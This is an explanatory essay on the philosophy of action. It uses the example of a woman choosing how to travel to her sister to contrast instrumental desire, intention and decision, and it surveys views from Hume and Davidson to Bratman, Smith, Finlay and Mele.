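# Deciding and Instrumental Desire: Two Ways Beliefs and Wants Lead to Action

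## What is the difference between deciding to act and coming to want a means?

Philosophers of action ask, among other things, how people go from wanting an end to being set on a particular way of reaching it. Someone who learns how to get what they want may come to want the means as well, and philosophers call this new want an instrumental desire. If they see several ways to get it, they may instead have to decide, which means making up their mind about which one to take.

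Maya wants to see her sister on Saturday. In case A, she learns on Thursday that a bus to her sister's town leaves at nine on Saturday morning, and she immediately wants to catch it. She doesn't weigh any options, because no alternative has come up. In case B, she learns of the bus and of a train that would also get her there. She is unsure which to take, and after a while she settles on the bus. In both cases, she may well be standing at the stop at five to nine on Saturday. But only in case B did she choose between options, and on some views her state of mind differed between the two cases all through Friday.

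### The terms

If Maya believes that a bus leaves at nine, she takes this to be true, and checking the timetable could show her that she is wrong. Her desire to see her sister can't be wrong in that way. It can only be satisfied or unsatisfied, and it inclines her toward whatever she thinks would satisfy it. Philosophers of action use "desire" very broadly. Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, preferred the term "pro attitude", which he applied to urges, moral views, social conventions, lifelong tastes and passing fancies. He also warned against confusing wanting to do something with judging it worth doing. A man might want all his life to drink a can of paint, for example, without ever thinking it a good idea.

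A means-end belief is a belief that doing or having one thing would bring about another, or make it more likely, such as Maya's belief that the nine o'clock bus would get her to her sister. A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake, as Maya's desire to see her sister presumably is. Ryan Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, recommends defining an instrumental desire as one that other desires and means-end beliefs rationally explain, which leaves open what such a desire is made of. Maya wants to catch the bus because she wants to see her sister and thinks the bus will take her there. She may also like buses, in which case she wants the ride for two reasons, only one of which is instrumental.

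Intention is hard to define, but the *Free Will Lexicon*, which Haggard, Mele and colleagues wrote to standardise terms across philosophy and psychology, gives a useful starting point. It says that someone who intends to do something is at least temporarily settled on doing it. A person can want to do something without being settled on it. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Michael Bratman explains that he could rationally want both to play basketball and to finish his paper that day, even if he knew he couldn't do both. But it would be irrational for him to intend both while knowing that.

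Intentions also differ in timing. A distal intention is an intention to do something later, and a proximal intention is one to do something now, which includes continuing what one is already doing. Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, contrast intending to go to the pub tomorrow with intending to leave the office for the pub this minute. Once Maya has decided on Thursday night to take Saturday's bus, she has a distal intention to catch it, and when the doors open on Saturday, she has a proximal intention to step on.

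On the main view discussed below, deciding to act is a momentary mental act of forming an intention. It is distinct from the deliberation that often comes first, and from deciding *that* something is the case. Maya might decide that the bus is more reliable than the train without deciding to take it.

Case B includes much of case A. Before Maya decides anything, she already wants the bus as a means and the train as a means, but she can act on only one of these instrumental desires. Deciding therefore adds to the other route to action rather than replacing it. It occurs when that route has produced more than one instrumental desire, or one that conflicts with something else she wants.

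### Intending without deciding

There is also a third case, case C. In case A, Maya wants to catch the bus, but the description leaves open whether she is settled on catching it. She might also want to sleep late on Saturday, in which case she still has to settle whether to catch the bus. In case C, she has no conflicting want, so she will probably just find herself intending to catch it, without ever having decided to.

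Case C is ordinary. Haggard and colleagues give the example of unlocking an office door in the morning. Someone who does this every day intends to do it and does it intentionally, but typically hasn't chosen to, partly because there was no uncertainty for a choice to resolve. Davidson allowed that most intentions may arise without conscious deliberation or decision. He wanted a broader notion of coming to have an intention, a change that can happen so slowly that the agent can't say when it happened.

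Ann Bumpus ties intentions closely to planning and means-end reasoning, and holds that many spontaneous actions involve no relevant intention. Ordinary usage seems to count against her view. Mele and colleagues gave 197 people short stories about actions that took little or no thought, and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the character had intended them. The average was 6.45 for a man who gets to work and turns on his computer, as he does on many days, and 1.40 for the same man accidentally making the computer crash when he starts checking his email. These answers are evidence of how people use the word "intended". They can't by themselves show that the man had a distinct mental state of intending, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who says that calling such routine acts intended stretches the concept.

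An instrumental desire, an intention acquired passively, and an intention formed by deciding are three different things. They are easy to confuse when comparing cases A and B, which can differ in two respects at once. The Maya of case A may merely want to catch the bus, while the Maya of case B intends to catch it and formed that intention by deciding. Comparing case B with case C shows what *deciding* contributes, because both Mayas intend to catch the bus but only the Maya of case B decided to. The contribution of *intending* can be seen by comparing case C with a Maya who wants to catch the bus but hasn't settled on it.

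The distinction is a little unclear. People usually make a decision when they feel uncertain about what to do, but perhaps they can also make one without feeling uncertain. Haggard and colleagues imagine hungry people who can have either their favourite meal or a banana for dinner. These people are never in doubt about which to have, yet it sounds fine to say that they chose the meal.

### From Hume to Bratman

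The classic text on wanting means is *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. He can't say why he hates pain, because avoiding pain is an ultimate end, something he doesn't want for the sake of anything further. He may also want health because he needs it for his work, and want the work for the money, and the money for the pleasure it buys. One instrumental desire can therefore derive from two ends, and it would presumably remain if he lost either one.

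Hume argued that the chains have to stop at something people want for its own sake. Reason never supplies that stopping point. It "directs only the impulse received from appetite or inclination" by showing people the means to happiness or the ways to avoid misery. Case A fits this account very well: the wish to see her sister supplies the impulse, and the news about the bus directs it toward the bus stop. Case B fits less well, because Maya has found two means in the timetables, and the passage has no step for a person who sees two ways to go and hasn't picked one. Hume didn't need such a step for his argument about the foundations of morals, but later writers who adopted his picture of motivation also left it out.

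Davidson gave the picture its modern form in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". He held that whenever people act for a reason, they have a pro attitude toward actions of some kind and a belief that what they are doing is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping it will do so. Davidson called this pair the primary reason for the action and argued that it also causes the action. The causal claim matters because people can have a reason for what they do and not do it for that reason. Maya might get on the nine o'clock bus only to escape a downpour, having momentarily forgotten that it goes to her sister's.

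Davidson's 1963 account has no separate state of intending. If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, the words "the intention" do not refer to anything in James. They redescribe his churchgoing in terms of the attitude and belief behind it. A man who pulls weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn must in some sense want to pull weeds, but Davidson saw no need to insist on a logical or psychological step from wanting the lawn to wanting to weed.

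Davidson had assumed that intending would be simple to understand through the actions people do with an intention, but he later wrote, "I was wrong." In "Intending" (1978), he observed that someone may intend to build a squirrel house without having decided to or reasoned about it, and may never do anything toward building it. He called this pure intending. An account that explains intentions through the actions people do with them can't explain this case, because there is no action. He couldn't treat the case as an oddity, because almost any action takes time. While he is writing the "a" of the word "action", he intends to write the "c", and his attitude to the finished word is hard to tell apart from the one he had a moment before he started. If intending is a state when nobody is acting on it, the same state is probably there during the action as well.

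The squirrel house example shows that an intention isn't an action, but it leaves open what sort of state an intention is. In *Davidson on pure intending*, Jeff Speaks (2009) asks his students why we shouldn't say it is just a desire and a belief, of the kind Davidson had already described, that the person hasn't yet acted on.

Davidson thought an intention was more than a want, because people want to do many things that they could do but don't intend to do. For example, he wanted to go to London the following week and thought he could, but he didn't intend to because the trip would interfere with things he wanted more. He also denied that an intention is a belief about what one will do. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may doubt that he is succeeding, but if he is making them, he is making them intentionally. Davidson proposed that an intention is an "all-out"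 judgement that an action is desirable, given everything the agent believes about how things will go. A mere want corresponds to the weaker judgement that the action is desirable in some respect. People can arrive at the all-out judgement by deciding, but they can also come to hold it without deciding.

Case B raises a difficulty for this. Suppose Maya finds the bus and the train equally good. Then she ought to judge the train as favourably as the bus, yet she ends up intending to take only the bus. Bratman pointed out that people sometimes settle in this way on one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. He concluded that intentions are states in their own right, and in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* he developed the planning theory, which treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action. Earlier writers had started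 from action, explained it by desires and beliefs, and hoped to explain intentions for the future in the same way. Bratman started instead from intentions for the future and asked what role they play in people's lives. He answered that they control conduct, that people tend not to reconsider them, and that people rely on them in further reasoning.

Most philosophers of action now agree with him that intentions don't reduce to desires and beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, though the simpler account is still fairly popular in ethics and the philosophy of mind. Some specialists also firmly defend it, including Neil Sinhababu in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. A smaller group, followers of Elizabeth Anscombe, rejects the assumption both camps share, that an intention is a mental state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia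 of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) entry. On their view, intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, so Maya's trip has in a sense begun on Thursday night.

### What turns on it

Suppose the railway halves its fares on Friday. In case A, Maya had never thought about the train, so the news gives her a second means to consider. In case B, she has already considered the train and made her decision, so whether the news changes her choice depends partly on whether she reopens the question. If an intention consists only of desires and beliefs, an observer who knew exactly what she believed, what she wanted and how much she wanted it would have all the psychological information needed to predict which means she chooses. If an intention is something more, that observer is missing a fact about her and will sometimes predict wrongly.

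The cases also differ in what Maya can be held responsible for. In case B she made a decision on Thursday night, and her sister could fairly ask why she made it before checking the price. In case A she came to want to go by bus when she learned the news. Her sister might ask why she wants that, but couldn't call her decision hasty, because Maya didn't make one.

Suppose that Maya's sister calls off the visit. If Maya had decided to take the bus, her intention now has no purpose. She ought to drop it, but if intentions are states of their own, she could fail to and still turn up at the stop on Saturday. It is less clear that a mere want for the bus could outlast the visit in the same way. If that want consists only of her wish to see her sister that day and her belief that the bus would take her there, it disappears as soon as either does, without Maya having to give it up separately.

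## How does a belief about means produce a new want?

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel asked how thirst can get someone to put a coin in a vending machine. It isn't puzzling that thirst makes people drink, but "thirst by itself does not motivate such technical undertakings", because the person also has to understand money and vending machines. Nagel thought that adding this knowledge still doesn't explain how it combines with thirst to produce the action. Similarly, it is easy to see why wanting to see her sister would get Maya to open the door when her sister knocks, but less obvious how it gets her to stand at a bus stop.

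Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, defends the view that all motivation comes from desires, and he starts with three simple explanations. Perhaps human minds just happen to work so that wanting an end and believing that something is a means to it together move people directly to take the means. Perhaps the combination instead produces a second desire, for the means, which moves them. Or perhaps people have a standing desire to take the means to whatever they want, which natural selection would presumably have favoured. Each explanation leaves much detail to cognitive science, but Nagel's worry is a different one.

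Nagel and Christine Korsgaard object that all three rest on facts about human psychology that could have been otherwise. Korsgaard points out that we can imagine a being who works out the means to her ends and isn't moved by what she has worked out. We can also imagine someone whose thirst makes him want to post letters. If thirst is linked to coins only because of how human minds happen to work, then a link between thirst and letters would be just as good in a mind that worked differently. But only putting coins in the vending machine makes sense as a response to thirst. Nagel and Korsgaard conclude that rational people can take the means because they recognise that it is the appropriate thing to do, and that this recognition can move them without help from a desire. If they are right that even buying a drink involves motivation that doesn't come from desire, there is less reason to think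 that moral or prudent action has to come from desire.

A defender of desire might reply, following Davidson, that a person's reason for acting is just a desire and a belief, so anyone moved by such a pair acts for a reason. Finlay also defends desire but doesn't think this reply works. Metal fatigue can be the reason why a plane crashed, but it doesn't count in favour of crashing. A desire and a belief are reasons in this same explanatory sense, whereas Nagel was asking how people respond to considerations that count in favour of what they do.

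### A new state, or the old ones combined?

When Maya hears about the bus, she comes to want to catch it. On what Cox calls the causal hypothesis, this want is a new mental state. Her wish to see her sister and her belief about the bus cause the want, which then helps motivate her to act.

Michael Smith held a rival view in *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, a 2004 debate with Harcourt. He held that an instrumental desire is "nothing over and above" the desire and the means-end belief that explain it, so long as these are suitably related. The condition matters because people don't always connect what they want with what they believe. A man can want to get rid of his cough and believe that honey is good for coughs without connecting the two, in which case he doesn't want honey. If he does connect them, then on Smith's view his wanting honey consists of the desire and the belief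 he already had.

Cox says this view is widely accepted and agrees with it, but thinks the usual argument for it is bad. The argument starts with Jane, who wants to keep her health and believes that exercise is a means to it. If she is fully rational, she must want to exercise. This seems to be more than a regularity, since there couldn't be a fully rational Jane with that wish and belief who had no desire at all to exercise. Such a tight connection needs an explanation, and the best one seems to be that wanting to exercise just consists of wanting health, believing that exercise is a means to it, and being rational.

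According to Cox, the argument relies on two different meanings of "fully rational". It could mean that Jane actually meets every requirement of rationality. In that case the connection is necessary, but only because rationality requires her to want to exercise. Her wanting to exercise is part of what makes her fully rational, so her being fully rational can't also be part of what makes up her wanting to exercise. Cox compares this to tax law. Anyone who fully complies with the law has paid their taxes, but paying taxes doesn't consist of being law-abiding. "Fully rational" could also mean that Jane is *disposed* to meet the requirements of rationality and nothing interferes. Then the connection isn't strictly necessary. At most, the laws of nature guarantee that a disposition shows itself in the right conditions, and it remains conceivable that it wouldn't. So neither meaning makes both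 steps of the argument work. Cox credits the core of this objection to Amy Kind, who raised it against a parallel argument about people's beliefs about their own minds.

If Cox is right, Smith's view is an empirical hypothesis about how people's minds work, and it might have been false. This makes it less useful against Nagel than it first looks. The claim that someone with the wish and the belief can't fail to want the means would have been a good reply to Nagel, but the argument for it has failed.

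### What happens when the end or the belief goes

Cox's preferred argument starts from how instrumental desires come and go. If Jane stops caring about her health, or becomes convinced that exercise doesn't help it, she will stop wanting to exercise, assuming she is rational and doesn't also enjoy exercise. The causal hypothesis and Smith's view can both allow for this, but Cox thinks Smith's view explains it better.

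Cox gives three reasons to favor Smith's view. The weakest is that a mind needs fewer separate states if its instrumental desires consist of states it has anyway. A somewhat better one is that if Jane wants health, believes that exercise brings it, and is rational, she is already disposed to exercise, so a separate desire to exercise would be redundant. Cox puts most weight on the fact that instrumental desires seem to depend on their sources for as long as they last. Smith's view explains this because a thing made of two parts stops existing when either part does. The causal hypothesis needs the further assumption that the desire stays dependent on its causes, as a lamp depends on its switch. Many effects outlast their causes, as when a fire keeps burning after the match is out. Even if instrumental desires usually stayed dependent, one would expect the dependence to fail now and then, leaving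 people with desires for means after the original desire or belief has gone, and Cox says that nobody has observed such desires.

Pruss (2010), in *Instrumental desire*, makes a similar argument from what he calls inertia. If a desire for a means were a state in its own right, he argues, a change of belief wouldn't remove it instantly, so for a while the person would have an instrumental desire without believing that its object was a means to anything they wanted. Pruss thinks this is impossible. Heath White replied in a comment on the post that someone could stop believing that a thing is a means to one particular end but still believe that it is a means to something or other they want, and this vaguer belief could sustain the desire. Pruss liked the reply but pointed out that the same problem arises if the person gives up the vaguer belief too.

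It isn't clear that stray desires are as rare as Cox suggests. People go into the kitchen wanting the scissors and find that they can't remember what for. Or suppose a friend mentions to Maya on Friday that the Saturday buses aren't running, and she takes this in as local news. On Saturday morning she may still want to catch the nine o'clock bus, until she realizes that there isn't one. A defender of Smith's view can reply that the person in the kitchen still has the purpose somewhere in memory, and that what survives in Maya is an intention or a habit rather than a desire. That may be right, but then the claim that nobody has observed a stray desire depends heavily on how we classify cases like these.

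Edward Harcourt raised a different objection to Smith, who had argued that there is something incoherent about wanting one thing, believing that another is necessary for it, and not wanting that other thing. Harcourt thinks that this only seems incoherent if we assume that people want every feature they know the object of their desire to have, and that this assumption is false. For example, someone who wants a slice of cake and knows that it will make her sleepy needn't want it to make her sleepy. In the same way, she can want something that she could only get by certain means without wanting those means.

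Harcourt adds that failing to want the means is sometimes rational, specifically when people want something they know is impossible for them. A man of sixty might love to play in a World Cup final. He knows that nobody gets there without training every day, but he has no desire to train every day. He doesn't seem irrational. Smith could reply that the man's wish and belief aren't suitably related, so they don't produce a desire to train. But the man has put the two thoughts together, so being suitably related must require more than that. Smith would then have to explain the relation without simply saying that it holds whenever the person wants the means.

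### Does wanting the end already include the means?

Finlay's own answer to Nagel is that motivation doesn't have to cross a gap from end to means. He starts from the claim, which he thinks Nagel and Korsgaard accept, that wanting an end essentially involves having some motivation toward it. This can't always be motivation to do the thing one wants. A father may want his children to be happy, but their being happy isn't something he can do. Nor is his want a wish to make them happy, since it would be satisfied just as well if they made themselves happy. But he can help to bring their happiness about. So motivation toward an end must be motivation toward making it the case. To believe that something is a means to an end is just to believe that it is a way of making the end the case, or of helping to. Anyone who wants an end therefore already has some motivation toward whatever they take to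 be the means.

If this is right, the being Korsgaard imagines is impossible. A creature who worked out how to get a drink and felt no pull toward doing so wouldn't want a drink. Finlay thinks the vending machine case looks puzzling only because Nagel described the action as putting a coin in a slot. If asked what he is doing, the man at the machine would probably say he is getting a drink, and it isn't surprising that thirst moved him to do that.

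One difficulty is that people want things and do nothing about them. Finlay discusses Jason, who is in love with his brother's wife, Libby, but hides it his whole life and never flirts with her or tries to damage the marriage. Finlay replies that motivation involves mental activity but needn't lead to outward behaviour. When Jason considers a job abroad, for instance, he may briefly count the distance from Libby against it before recoiling from the thought. Protecting an end in this way is a step toward it, and so is even looking for a way to reach it. Finlay can therefore also account for someone who wants a soda but has only prized commemorative quarters to pay with. That person may reasonably leave the machine alone while looking for another way to get a drink.

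This makes the account hard to refute, but it also means that the motivation it guarantees is minimal. Nagel wanted to know how thirst gets people to put the coin in, and so far Finlay has shown only that it gets them to do something, perhaps only mentally. He answers that pursuing an end is progressive. Once someone has found a satisfactory means and nothing competes with it, the only way to go on pursuing the end is to take that means. This is plausible for buying a soda, but less so for a severely depressed person who wants to see her friends, has their numbers and nothing else to do, and doesn't call them. Finlay would have to say either that some hidden motive is holding her back or that she has stopped actively wanting to see them. He accepts that his explanation fails if motivation isn't essential to desire. Some philosophers think that desire consists instead in feelings, judgements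 about what is good, or the way certain outcomes reinforce behaviour.

Finlay and Smith agree that Maya needs no mental state beyond her wish to see her sister and her belief about the bus, but they describe her differently. Smith holds that she does want to catch the bus, and that this want consists of the wish and the belief. Finlay holds that, strictly speaking, she wants only to see her sister, and that this one desire now moves her toward the bus.

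We can't tell whether Maya has a new want just from the fact that she would *say* she wants to catch the bus. In *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, Dealy (2024) notes that he wants a new car, and that it is also true that he wants to have a new car and an even number of hairs on his head. But only the wish for the car affects what he thinks and feels. He daydreams about the car and never about the combination, and he wouldn't be disappointed to get the car and have an odd number of hairs. Similarly, if the bus broke down and Maya's sister offered to drive over instead, Maya probably wouldn't be disappointed about the bus. But she may have spent Friday noticing bus stops, which suggests that the want for the bus had at least some effect on her thinking.

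### Intentions instead of desires

David Chan argued in 2004 that what people call a desire for a means is really an intention. He thinks that desires for means have no role of their own in motivating people, and that we don't need to suppose they exist for any other reason. He also thinks that wanting something for its own sake and being set on something as a means are distinct enough to be two kinds of state.

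This fits case C very well, where Maya finds herself intending to catch the bus. Case B is harder because Maya seems to want both the bus and the train before she chooses, and she can't rationally intend to take both. Chan would presumably have to say that until Maya chooses, she wants neither, and only wants to see her sister and believes that there are two ways to do it.

People can also want means that nobody can intend, such as good weather. If snow would close the road, Maya may want it to hold off until Sunday, and only because of the visit. Smith makes the related point that only some of a person's means-end beliefs concern actions open to them, so the connection between instrumental rationality and intention is fairly indirect. Chan could call Maya's attitude a hope rather than a desire, but we would still be explaining how it comes from another desire and a belief about what would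 help.

### How strong is a desire for a means?

How much Maya wants to catch the bus presumably depends on how much she wants to see her sister and how much difference she thinks the bus will make. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, turns this into a rule. The motivational force that a desire gives to an action is the strength of the desire multiplied by the change that the person believes the action would make to the probability of its being satisfied:

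force = strength × (probability if she acts − probability if she doesn't)

Suppose Maya's desire to see her sister has a strength of 10. She thinks she has a 0.5 chance of seeing her as things stand, and that setting an alarm for Saturday morning would raise this to 0.7. The force in favour of setting the alarm is 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2.

To predict what someone will do, Sinhababu adds up the forces for and against each action. Say Maya also has a desire of strength 4 to sleep late, and thinks the alarm would lower her chance of doing so from 0.9 to 0.3. The force of this desire is 4 × (−0.6) = −2.4. The total is −0.4, so she leaves the alarm off, even though she wants to see her sister two and a half times as much as she wants to sleep. The weaker desire has the greater force because the alarm makes a bigger difference to her chance of satisfying it. On Sinhababu's theory, people always do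 whatever maximises their expected desire satisfaction, meaning the satisfaction they would get from each possible outcome, weighted by how likely they think the outcome is.

Smith has a similar idea but uses it to defend a distinct kind of rationality concerned with means. The blog post *Instrumental Rationality* (2007) describes his reply to Joseph Raz, who had argued that there is no such kind. Raz's example was a teacher who cares about teaching well and believes that this requires detailed comments on essays, but doesn't write any. Raz saw this as the same weakness found in a teacher who believes he ought to care about teaching but doesn't. Smith answered that there is a distinctive capacity to "multiply out" the strength of a desire for an end and one's confidence in the means. People can have this capacity to different degrees and can fail to use it, whereas Sinhababu's rule describes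 what moves people whether or not they reason well.

The rule needs care when there are several steps between an action and an end. The alarm helps Maya only by helping her catch the bus. Suppose she thinks it would raise her chance of catching the bus from 0.2 to 0.6, and that catching the bus would raise her chance of seeing her sister from 0.4 to 0.9. (These figures fit the earlier ones, since her overall chance of seeing her sister is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5 without the alarm and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7 with it.) Her desire to catch the bus then has a strength of 10 × 0.5 = 5, and the force it gives to setting the alarm is 5 × 0.4 = 2.

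This is the same 2 as before, calculated in two stages. But if the desire to catch the bus were a further desire with its own force, we would have to add the two figures and get 4. If Maya also wanted to be awake by eight, as a means to catching the bus, we would get 6. This can't be right. Suppose that instead of setting the alarm she could ask a neighbour for a lift, which she thinks of as a single step and which would raise her chance of seeing her sister from 0.5 to 0.8. The force in favour of asking is 3. This ought to outweigh the force in favour of setting the alarm, because asking gives her a better chance of what she wants. But with the extra desires added in, the force in favour of the alarm would be greater, at 4 or 6, just because she had thought about that route in more detail.

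Pruss uses the simplest version of this problem to argue that instrumental desires aren't separate states. In his example, a perfectly rational person is certain that some means is both necessary and sufficient for her end. Her desire for the end already moves her toward the means with its full strength. If a separate desire for the means added to that strength, she would be moved toward the means more strongly than she wants the end, which would be irrational.

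The argument assumes that a separate desire would add to the motivation, which White denied in his comments. Someone who accepts the causal hypothesis could say that Maya's wish to see her sister moves her only through her desire to catch the bus, so the two states share a single motivation that shouldn't be counted twice. If so, Cox's worry that a separate desire would have nothing to do is also much weaker, because the desire would be how the wish and the belief move her. White compared this with belief: someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, will conclude that the match is off, and hardly anyone thinks this conclusion is just the other two beliefs. He was also suspicious of the idea of motivational strength, and asked what makes it true that someone is more motivated to do one thing than another when they are doing neither. Pruss agreed that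 motivation is obscure and said that his arguments were aimed only at people who hold the standard view of it.

Sinhababu avoids double counting by having all the force come from the final desire, which favours the end and each event in the chain leading to it, where each event makes the next more likely. But elsewhere he says that reasoning *creates* a desire for the means when it combines a desire for an end with a belief that the means would make the end more likely. In a symposium on his theory, King quotes this rule and asks how desires and beliefs combine. Nagel asked much the same question about thirst and vending machines. The product rule gives the size of the result, but it doesn't explain how the two states combine to produce it.

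### Wanting a sign

Some wants come from other wants without a belief about means. Dealy describes Tom, who has texted Judy to ask whether she likes him and very much wants the answer "yes". He wants that answer because it would be a sign that she likes him, not for its own sake or because he thinks it would cause her to like him. Dealy calls this a signatory desire, a term he takes from Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley. A signatory desire for one thing comes from a desire for another, together with a belief that the first is a sign of the second and not a cause of it. Like instrumental desires, signatory desires lapse when the belief goes. If Tom found out that Judy's brother had her phone, he would stop caring what the reply said.

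Dealy doesn't think Tom wants the text only as a means to knowing how Judy feels. Suppose hackers have encrypted Tom's messages and he will never be able to read them. He may still hope there is a "yes" among them. Dealy also imagines a dying man, Damon, who wants it to be true that Atlantis existed. Damon hopes there are Atlantean artefacts on the ocean floor, although he has given up on ever finding out. These cases are somewhat persuasive, but Dealy's own example of the car and the hairs casts doubt on them. It is hard to tell whether Tom's hope for a message he can't read has any effect in his mind beyond that of his hope about Judy.

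Donny's case is more telling because he can act. He believes that an extremely reliable predictor has posted him a million dollars if, and only if, she foresaw that he would bowl a strike tonight. Nothing he does now can change whether the money is in the post. He doesn't enjoy bowling, but he wants to bowl a strike because it would be a sign that the money is coming, and going bowling is a means to bowling a strike. Dealy argues that Donny therefore has a reason to go, but an inferior one. Reasons based on things he wants for their own sake can override it.

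The product rule gives different results for Donny depending on how we read it. If the rule uses the probability of the money *given that* he bowls, his desire for the money directly motivates him to bowl, and we don't need to mention his desire for a strike. If it uses the difference bowling would make to the probability of the money, his desire for the money doesn't motivate him to bowl. Sinhababu writes of how acting will "affect" the probability, which suggests the second reading. On that reading, Donny's motivation to go bowling must come from his desire for a strike, and the rule can't explain how strong that desire is, because he doesn't think a strike would help bring him the money.

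Smith could deal with Donny by letting a belief about signs take the place of the usual belief about means, and so could someone who accepts the causal hypothesis. Donny's case is harder for Finlay. He holds that wanting something is being motivated to help bring it about, and Donny knows that a strike won't help to make him rich.

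## What happens when someone decides?

In case B, Maya's beliefs about the timetables leave her wanting to catch the bus and also wanting to catch the train. At some point on Thursday night she stops wondering which to take and intends to take the bus. Mele (2003), in *Deciding*, defends the view introduced earlier, on which she forms this intention in a single momentary act. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, lists Harry Frankfurt, Robert Kane and John Searle among the other philosophers who see decisions roughly this way.

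Deciding is momentary, so it doesn't include the thinking that leads up to it. A student who says she was up all night deciding to major in English spent the night deliberating or fretting, and made the decision at the end. Mele holds that an intention arises in the act of forming it, so on his view Maya doesn't first decide to take the bus and then, as a result, start intending to take it.

In *Free Will and Science*, Mele describes the act more fully as "executive assent to a first-person plan of action". A plan is a representation of something to do, and it can be as simple as the thought of bending one's wrist. Maya might admire the plan of going by train, find it too complicated, or hope she never has to carry it out. Executive assent differs from these attitudes because it leaves her settled on carrying out the plan, at least for now.

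Mele describes taking part in an experiment in which people bend a wrist whenever they like and then report when they first became aware of an urge or decision to do it. He waited for an urge, but none came, so he began saying "now!" silently to himself and bending his wrist straight away. He thought of each "now!" as expressing a decision. In a later chapter (in Feltz, Missal and Sims, eds., 2020), he adds that he had a series of equally good moments to choose from and picked one arbitrarily. If he is right, people can decide on an option without finding it better than the others. But this is one person's report, and he already believed that decisions are momentary acts when he looked for one.

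### Intentions that arrive without a decision

Mele came up with the example, also used by Haggard and colleagues, of a man who habitually unlocks his office door without deciding to. Suppose that one morning the man, whom Mele calls Al, hears a fight going on inside. He might then stop to consider whether to unlock the door or walk away, and he might decide to unlock it. He intends to unlock the door on ordinary mornings too, but on those mornings he has no question to settle about whether to do it.

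Habit and normal conditions already explain where Al's intention came from, so we don't need to suppose that he also performed an act of forming it. If we said that he did perform one, too quickly to notice, we would presumably also have to say that he decided to take out his key and to turn it, and we would need another word for what he does when he hears the fight.

A person can also acquire an intention passively through deliberation, not just through habit. Shepherd points out that someone may deliberate and judge one option best, and this judgement may then cause the intention by itself if nothing motivates them to do otherwise. Suppose Maya notices that the train gets in after lunch, concludes that the bus is better, and then intends to take the bus. She has deliberated, but on this view she may not have made a decision.

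Richard Holton seems to give decisions a larger role. According to the PhilArchive abstract of his paper *The Act of Choice* (2006), he thinks that once the question of what to do has come up, people typically need to make a choice before they act. Holton's view fits people who judge that they should ring the dentist today but don't form an intention to do it. Shepherd's fits Maya if the bus is clearly better and she has no lingering wish to take the train. It is hard to see how she could tell by introspection whether she had made a decision or had only reached a conclusion that led her to act.

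### Being unsettled

Mele believes that uncertainty about what to do is part of what prompts every decision. Coffman (2021), in *Blameworthiness, Willings, and Practical Decisions*, includes a similar condition in the definition of a practical decision, which is essentially intentional and resolves an unsettledness about what to do that the person felt beforehand. This unsettledness is the main difference between decisions and other ways of coming to intend something.

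Someone who isn't settled on doing something isn't necessarily unsettled about it. On Wednesday, Maya hadn't heard of the bus, so she wasn't settled on catching it, but she wasn't unsettled about it either, because she had no question about it in mind. Mele makes the same point about rocks, which are neither certain nor uncertain about anything. Practical unsettledness is a state of mind about something, such as whether to take the bus or the train, and it feels like something to be in it. Al isn't in this state on an ordinary morning, even just before he comes to intend to unlock his door.

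Mele often calls the state "uncertainty". Coffman prefers "unsettledness", because "uncertainty" suggests that a new belief would be enough to end it. Mele's own example of Ed shows why it might not be. Someone has insulted Ed, and he wants to retaliate more than he wants to let it go. He also thinks he probably will, based on his past behavior. But he has moral qualms and is still deliberating. Ed already has a prediction about what he will do, and becoming more confident in it wouldn't answer his question about what *to* do.

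People can also change their minds without being unsettled. In a variant of another of Mele's cases, Alex is about to cut his own hand with a knife when, in mid-movement, an intention not to cut it replaces his intention to cut it. He didn't form the new intention, and he never wondered what to do.

The hungry people who have no doubt when they choose their favourite meal over a banana are a problem for this account. By Mele's standard they make no decision, but the lexicon by Haggard and colleagues, a project Mele directed, says we may identify deciding with choosing. Perhaps people call this a choice only because two things were on offer, whether or not the diners performed a special mental act.

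Very quick decisions are harder for Shepherd to account for. He considers someone who sees two equally good options and takes one immediately. He suggests that even this person may briefly notice how alike the options are, be uncertain for a moment, and then see that it doesn't matter which one they take. He accepts that if the person didn't deliberate even briefly, acquiring the intention wasn't an intentional action. This is consistent, but if the uncertainty can be too brief for anyone to notice, it's doubtful that the person *felt* it.

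Whether someone has decided can matter morally. Michael Zimmerman imagines an assassin who is about to decide to shoot when a sneeze prevents him from deciding. Zimmerman can't see how the sneeze could make the assassin less culpable, any more than a bird flying into the path of his bullet could. Coffman disagrees, because the assassin who sneezes hasn't yet settled on shooting and might not do so. He therefore isn't yet as blameworthy as he would be if he had decided. This seems right if the decision was still open. If the assassin was certain to decide to shoot without the sneeze, then the sneeze seems much more like the bird, which doesn't make him less culpable.

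### What makes deciding intentional?

When Maya intentionally steps onto the bus on Saturday, the usual explanation is that an intention to step on starts and guides her movement. If deciding is also an intentional action, her decision to take the bus doesn't have a similar explanation, because she didn't first intend to decide to take it. Shepherd says that people rarely if ever have intentions like this, because they would be superfluous. Anyone ready to intend to decide to take the bus could simply intend to take it.

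Mele proposed a less specific intention. Before she decides, Maya intends to decide *what to do*, which leaves the answer open. This intention can set off her act of deciding, especially if it is an intention to decide right now, but it can't guide the act through to its end, because the act is momentary. Mele's proposal is an instance of the prior-intention thesis, the more general claim that every decision is intentional at least partly because of the content of some intention the person already had.

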